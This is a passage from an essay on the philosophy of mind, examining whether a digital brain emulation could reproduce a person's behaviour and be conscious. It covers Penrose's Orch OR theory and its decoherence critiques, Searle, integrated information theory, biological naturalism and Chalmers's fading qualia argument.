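Chalmers objects to step 2, where the mathematician is certain of being sound. Consider the sentence "I do not believe this sentence." If I believed it, I would believe something false. If I am certain that I never believe anything false, I must conclude that I don't believe the sentence. But that conclusion is the sentence itself, so I now believe it. This contradiction arises for any reasoner who is certain of being sound, computer or not, so it can't show that people aren't computers.

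Penrose (1996) replied by limiting the argument to statements that a given computation never stops. These include Gödel's sentences but not the troublesome sentence about belief. This may remove Chalmers's contradiction, but the argument still concerns an idealised mathematician whose methods of proof never fail. Real mathematicians make mistakes, and an upload would only have to reason as well as the original person did.

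Penrose's argument also depends on abilities that extend without limit, but people live for a limited time and can tell apart only a limited number of sights and sounds. In principle, a finite table could list what a person would do after every possible history of experience, and a computer could look up the answers. Nobody could build such a table, and it would be a simulation and not an emulation. But because it could exist in principle, no one's lifetime of behaviour is strictly uncomputable.

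### Quantum effects in microtubules

If thought is uncomputable, something physical in the brain must be uncomputable too. Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff suggest that it happens in microtubules, whose walls consist of a protein called tubulin. In quantum physics, a particle can be in a superposition, a combination of two states at once. In Penrose and Hameroff's theory, orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), many tubulins share a superposition until gravity makes it collapse. Each collapse produces a moment of experience, and its outcome is not computable. The time before collapse is

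t = ħ/E,

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and E is the gravitational energy of separating the superposed masses. The original version of the theory set t at 25 milliseconds, to match a brain rhythm of 40 cycles per second. This requires about 2 × 10^10 tubulins, according to *Quantum theories of consciousness* (Ma and Wang, 2026).

The superposition would have to survive that long in warm, wet tissue. Contact with surrounding particles destroys superpositions through a process called decoherence. In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (Tegmark, 1999), the physicist Max Tegmark calculated how quickly this would happen. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane. If the neuron were both firing and not firing, collisions would end the superposition in about 10^−20 seconds. For microtubules, Tegmark used

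τ ≈ a³√(mkT) ÷ (N g q² s),

where a is the distance to the nearest ion outside, m is the ion's mass, k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature, N is the number of charges in superposition, g is the electrical force constant, q is the charge of an electron and s is the distance between the two superposed positions. With s about equal to the microtubule's width of 24 nanometres, τ is about 10^−13 seconds. The brain processes that matter for thought take at least a thousandth of a second, ten billion times as long.

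Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński replied in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?* that Tegmark had tested the wrong model. In their model, the superposed positions are only about the width of an atomic nucleus apart. This makes s some ten million times smaller and τ ten million times longer, or about 10^−6 seconds. Further corrections for tubulin's electrical properties raise τ to between 10^−5 and 10^−4 seconds, which is still at least 250 times too short for a 25-millisecond collapse. The three reach 10^−2 to 10^−1 seconds only by also assuming that ordered water and a gel of protein filaments shield the microtubules.

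They also objected that in Tegmark's formula superpositions last longer at higher temperatures, the opposite of what physicists observe. The 2004 paper *Quantum Models of Mind* identifies a mistake about temperature in this criticism. Tegmark also argues, without relying on the details of microtubules, that even a well-shielded quantum system would have to affect ordinary neurons to influence thought, and that contact with them would end its superposition.

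Since 2014, Orch OR has allowed much faster collapses, which take around 10^−7 seconds. This makes decoherence less of a problem but increases the number of tubulins that must act together, because a shorter t requires a larger E. Ma and Wang put the number at 10^15, about one in ten thousand of the brain's tubulins.

Detectors deep underground have tested a related prediction, that collapsing matter emits faint radiation. The prediction comes from a model of gravitational collapse by the physicist Lajos Diósi. *Have underground radiation measurements refuted the Orch OR theory?* (2023) explains that the measurements rule out a version of Orch OR based on this model. For that version to fit the measurements, a collapse would have to involve 4 × 10^23 tubulins, about 40,000 times as many as the brain contains. The measurements do not rule out other versions of the theory.

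Supporters point to newer experiments. Ma and Wang describe laboratory studies in which light energy moved about 6.6 nanometres along microtubules, in a way that is hard to explain with classical physics, and lasted about 10^−8 seconds. Anaesthetics shortened the distance it moved. *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* (Khan, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that rats given a drug that stabilises microtubules took longer to lose consciousness under the anaesthetic isoflurane. Michael Wiest, whose laboratory ran the experiment, argues that it supports Orch OR in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported* (Wiest, 2025).

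The rat result suggests that anaesthetics act partly through microtubules, but it isn't evidence of a quantum state. Microtubules also carry materials around the cell, so a drug that alters them could affect neurons without any quantum effect. For example, isoflurane might weaken synapses by disrupting this transport, though Wiest thinks existing studies count against that explanation. The light experiments show quantum effects in isolated microtubules, but they don't show that the brain uses these effects to think. In *On the Potential of Microtubules for Scalable Quantum Computation* (Mavromatos, Mershin and Nanopoulos, 2025), three other supporters predict coherence lasting about 10^−6 seconds and propose experiments to look for it.

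### What a quantum brain would require

Quantum effects wouldn't necessarily make the brain uncomputable. A conventional computer can calculate anything that a standard quantum computer can, but it may take impossibly long. The general method for simulating n quantum bits, or qubits, stores up to 2^n numbers. For 300 qubits, that is about 2 × 10^90 numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

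Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that the brain has 10^16 microtubules. If each stored one qubit and all of them shared a quantum state, no conventional computer could simulate them. The estimate looks too high. They assume 7.1 microtubules per square micrometre of neuron, an average length of 769 micrometres, and that neurons fill a thirtieth of the brain. For a brain of 1.4 × 10^15 cubic micrometres, this gives

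(1.4 × 10^15 ÷ 30) × 7.1 ÷ 769 ≈ 4 × 10^11 microtubules.

Simulating that many connected qubits would still be hopeless. But if only microtubules in the same neuron share a state, the lower count gives about four qubits per neuron, which any laptop could simulate, instead of the 130,000 that Sandberg and Bostrom calculate. Orch OR would still be infeasible to simulate, because it treats each tubulin as a unit and a neuron has roughly a billion of them.

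A quantum computer could in principle emulate a brain that used ordinary quantum physics. If Penrose is right, even a quantum computer wouldn't work, because his theory requires physics that no computer of any kind could calculate. Sandberg and Bostrom rate it "very unlikely" that an emulation would need quantum computation.

### Continuous signals and impractical computations

Because the brain's signals vary continuously, many people doubt that a digital computer could imitate it. A machine that used infinitely precise quantities could in theory calculate things that no digital computer can, but the brain is too noisy to depend on infinite precision. If imitating the noise required true randomness, engineers could connect a physical random number generator to the computer.

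A more practical worry is that the brain might be computable but take too much computing power to simulate. The highest estimate in Sandberg and Bostrom's table, for a model of every molecule, is 10^43 FLOP/s. At 10^12 FLOP per joule, Sharma's figure for current technology, this would take 10^31 watts, the output of about 26,000 suns. The Colossus data centre, at 10^20 FLOP/s, would need 10^23 seconds to simulate one second of thought, more than 200,000 times the age of the universe. If an emulation needed this much detail, no digital computer would suffice in practice, even though the brain would be computable in principle, contrary to Penrose's view.

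### Searle and the simulated storm

The philosopher John Searle accepted that a computer might simulate a brain perfectly, but argued that this would not produce a mind, just as a simulated storm makes nobody wet. In Searle's best-known thought experiment, published in 1980, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers written questions by following a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. The answers are perfect, yet the person understands none of them. Searle concluded that following a program isn't enough for understanding.

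Searle also considered a program that copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. The person in the room now opens and closes valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. Searle thought that neither the person nor the pipes would understand Chinese. He believed that consciousness depends on causal powers of the brain's biology, much as digestion depends on the chemistry of the stomach. He thought another kind of machine might have the same powers, but it wouldn't get them by running a program.

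The comparison with a simulated storm, which gets nothing wet, works only if consciousness is like rain in that simulating it doesn't produce it. A simulated calculator really adds, because adding consists of getting from the right inputs to the right outputs by the right steps. Functionalists think minds are more like calculators than storms. *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) points out that it is just as hard to see how 10^11 neurons could produce experience, and they do, so the oddness of a conscious system made of water pipes is weak evidence that such a system is impossible.

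### Integrated information theory

According to integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004 and Christof Koch has helped to develop, consciousness depends on how a system's physical parts affect one another. A quantity called Φ (phi) measures how much causal structure would be lost if the system were divided into independent parts. If two switches each copy the other's last position, each affects the other, so Φ is above zero. If the connection is cut in one direction, only one switch affects the other, and Φ falls to zero.

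The hardware matters, not the program. In a brain, billions of neurons act directly on one another. In a conventional computer, the numbers that represent two connected neurons sit in separate memory cells, which don't act on each other until a processor fetches both. In 2024, Tononi, Koch and colleagues analysed a network of four units and a small computer that simulated it exactly. By their calculation, the network formed a single whole, while the computer broke up into many small fragments.

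An upload on a conventional computer could therefore behave exactly like the original person yet have no unified experience. The same model might be conscious on neuromorphic hardware whose physical connections resembled the brain's. Many existing neuromorphic chips may not qualify, because they use one circuit to update hundreds of simulated neurons in turn and send spikes over shared links. A suitable machine might need a separate circuit for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons and a physical link for each of its 10^14 or more synapses, and these requirements can't be expressed in FLOP/s.

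The theory is controversial. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed in 2014 that a large, simple grid of logic gates could have a higher Φ than a brain while doing nothing intelligent, and Tononi accepted that such a grid could be conscious. Nobody can calculate Φ for a whole brain, because there are far too many ways to divide it. The prediction about uploads is also very hard to test, because an emulation moved from ordinary chips to neuromorphic ones would describe its experiences in the same words on both.

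### Does a mind have to be alive?

Searle called his position biological naturalism. The neuroscientist Anil Seth defended a newer version in a 2025 article, *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. Seth argues that the brain's basic task is to keep the body alive by predicting and regulating its internal state, and that experience probably arises from this. A computer's program is separate from its hardware, so it can run unchanged on another machine. Neurons don't have this separation, because their signalling is closely tied to the chemistry that keeps them alive. Seth thinks people too readily assume that computation is enough for consciousness, though he doesn't claim to have proved that consciousness requires life.

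The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith also emphasises metabolism, the chemical activity by which cells maintain themselves. This activity happens at the scale of molecules, amid constant random motion in water. It contributes to large-scale patterns, such as electrical rhythms across the brain, that a computer can represent but doesn't itself have. Godfrey-Smith thinks these patterns may be part of what makes a system conscious.

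Rosa Cao, another philosopher, reaches a similar conclusion while accepting functionalism. Besides firing, a neuron responds to drifting gases such as nitric oxide, to temperature and to its energy supply, and it changes the blood flow around it. A replacement that did all this might have to be made of much the same material. Minds would still depend on what their parts do, as functionalists believe, but very few materials could do those things.

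This is a strong objection to replacing neurons one at a time with chips. It is weaker against scan-and-copy, because a complete emulation has no living cells to supply with nitric oxide. The program can track the gas as a number, though this takes more computing. That still leaves Searle's question of whether simulating the gas is enough.

### The fading qualia argument

Chalmers offers the best-known argument that the material doesn't matter. A system's functional organisation consists of its parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which those states depend on one another and on outside inputs. Chalmers argues that two systems with the same organisation, at a fine enough level to fix all their behaviour, have the same experiences. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. The argument begins by assuming the opposite:

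1. Suppose a silicon robot has the same functional organisation as a conscious person but no experience.
2. Surgeons replace the person's neurons one by one with chips that do the same jobs. The organisation never changes, so neither does the behaviour, and the person ends up like the robot.
3. Somewhere along the way, experience must either vanish suddenly or fade.
4. If it vanishes suddenly, replacing one neuron, or even a few molecules in it, wipes out a whole field of experience. No known fundamental law of nature contains such a jump.
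5. If it fades, someone halfway through, whom Chalmers calls Joe, sees pale pink where he used to see bright red. Yet Joe sincerely describes the colours as vivid.
6. Joe is rational, attentive and has nothing wrong with his thinking. It is very implausible that he could be so mistaken about his own experience.
7. The robot is therefore probably conscious after all.

Critics mostly reject step 6. People with blindness denial insist they can see when they can't, so people can be badly wrong about their own experience. Chalmers replies that their reasoning is impaired and Joe's isn't. But anyone who doubts that the robot's reports are evidence of experience has little reason to trust Joe's, since the same organisation produces both. Joe's reasoning may be unimpaired and still give the wrong answer, because by step 2 he would say the same thing whatever he felt.

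Searle imagined that Joe would notice and want to cry out that he was going blind, but would hear his own voice calmly describing a red object. Chalmers answers that nothing in Joe's brain could account for this horror, because the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before and nothing in the chips corresponds to a new belief.

The dancing qualia argument supposes that the silicon version of someone would see blue where the person sees red. There must then be two stages between all neurons and all silicon that differ by no more than a tenth of the brain but produce noticeably different experiences. Surgeons could install the silicon version of that tenth as a backup and add a switch. Flipping the switch would make an apple look blue instead of red, flipping it again would make the apple look red, and the person would notice nothing. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe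 than Joe's mistake.

In *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument*, van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima contend that the argument relies on an ambiguity. A simpler problem is that the person's report can't show whether the experience changed. To notice a change, a person has to compare the present with a memory, and the switch leaves every comparison the same, so the person would report a steady red apple either way. Chalmers accepts that neither of his arguments is a proof.

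If the arguments work, they apply to ordinary computers as well as to brains made of separate chips. Chalmers imagines replacing the neurons with tiny people, then having each person take over the work of more neurons, until one person updates written records for the whole brain. A processor in a 20,000-chip emulation would do something similar for about four million neurons. Defenders of integrated information theory would object that merging the workers changes the physical causes, even if the written records still follow the same rules.

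The arguments don't show that a computer can reproduce the brain's organisation. In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen notes that Chalmers's principle could be true even if only neurons, glia and similar materials can have the necessary organisation. Cao could therefore accept the principle and still doubt that a digital upload would be conscious.

### What each view implies for capacity

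| View | Could a digital computer reproduce the behaviour? | Would it be conscious? | What a conscious upload would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionalism (Chalmers) | Yes, if brain activity is computable | Yes | A finite number of FLOP/s, depending on the level of detail |
| Quantum computing in neurons, using known physics | In principle, but perhaps far too slowly | Depends on the theory | Probably a quantum computer |
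| Orch OR (Penrose and Hameroff) | No | No | A machine that uses uncomputable physics |
| Searle's biological naturalism | Yes | No | A machine with the brain's causal powers; no amount of computing is enough |
| Integrated information theory | Yes | Not on conventional hardware | Physical connections like the brain's |
| Seth's biological naturalism | Possibly | Probably not | Perhaps something alive |
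| Godfrey-Smith and Cao | Possibly, with enough detail | Doubtful | Parts that do much of what living cells do |

The first view is the only one on which an estimate in FLOP/s describes what a conscious upload would need. On most of the others, the estimate could still describe how much computing it would take to reproduce a person's behaviour.
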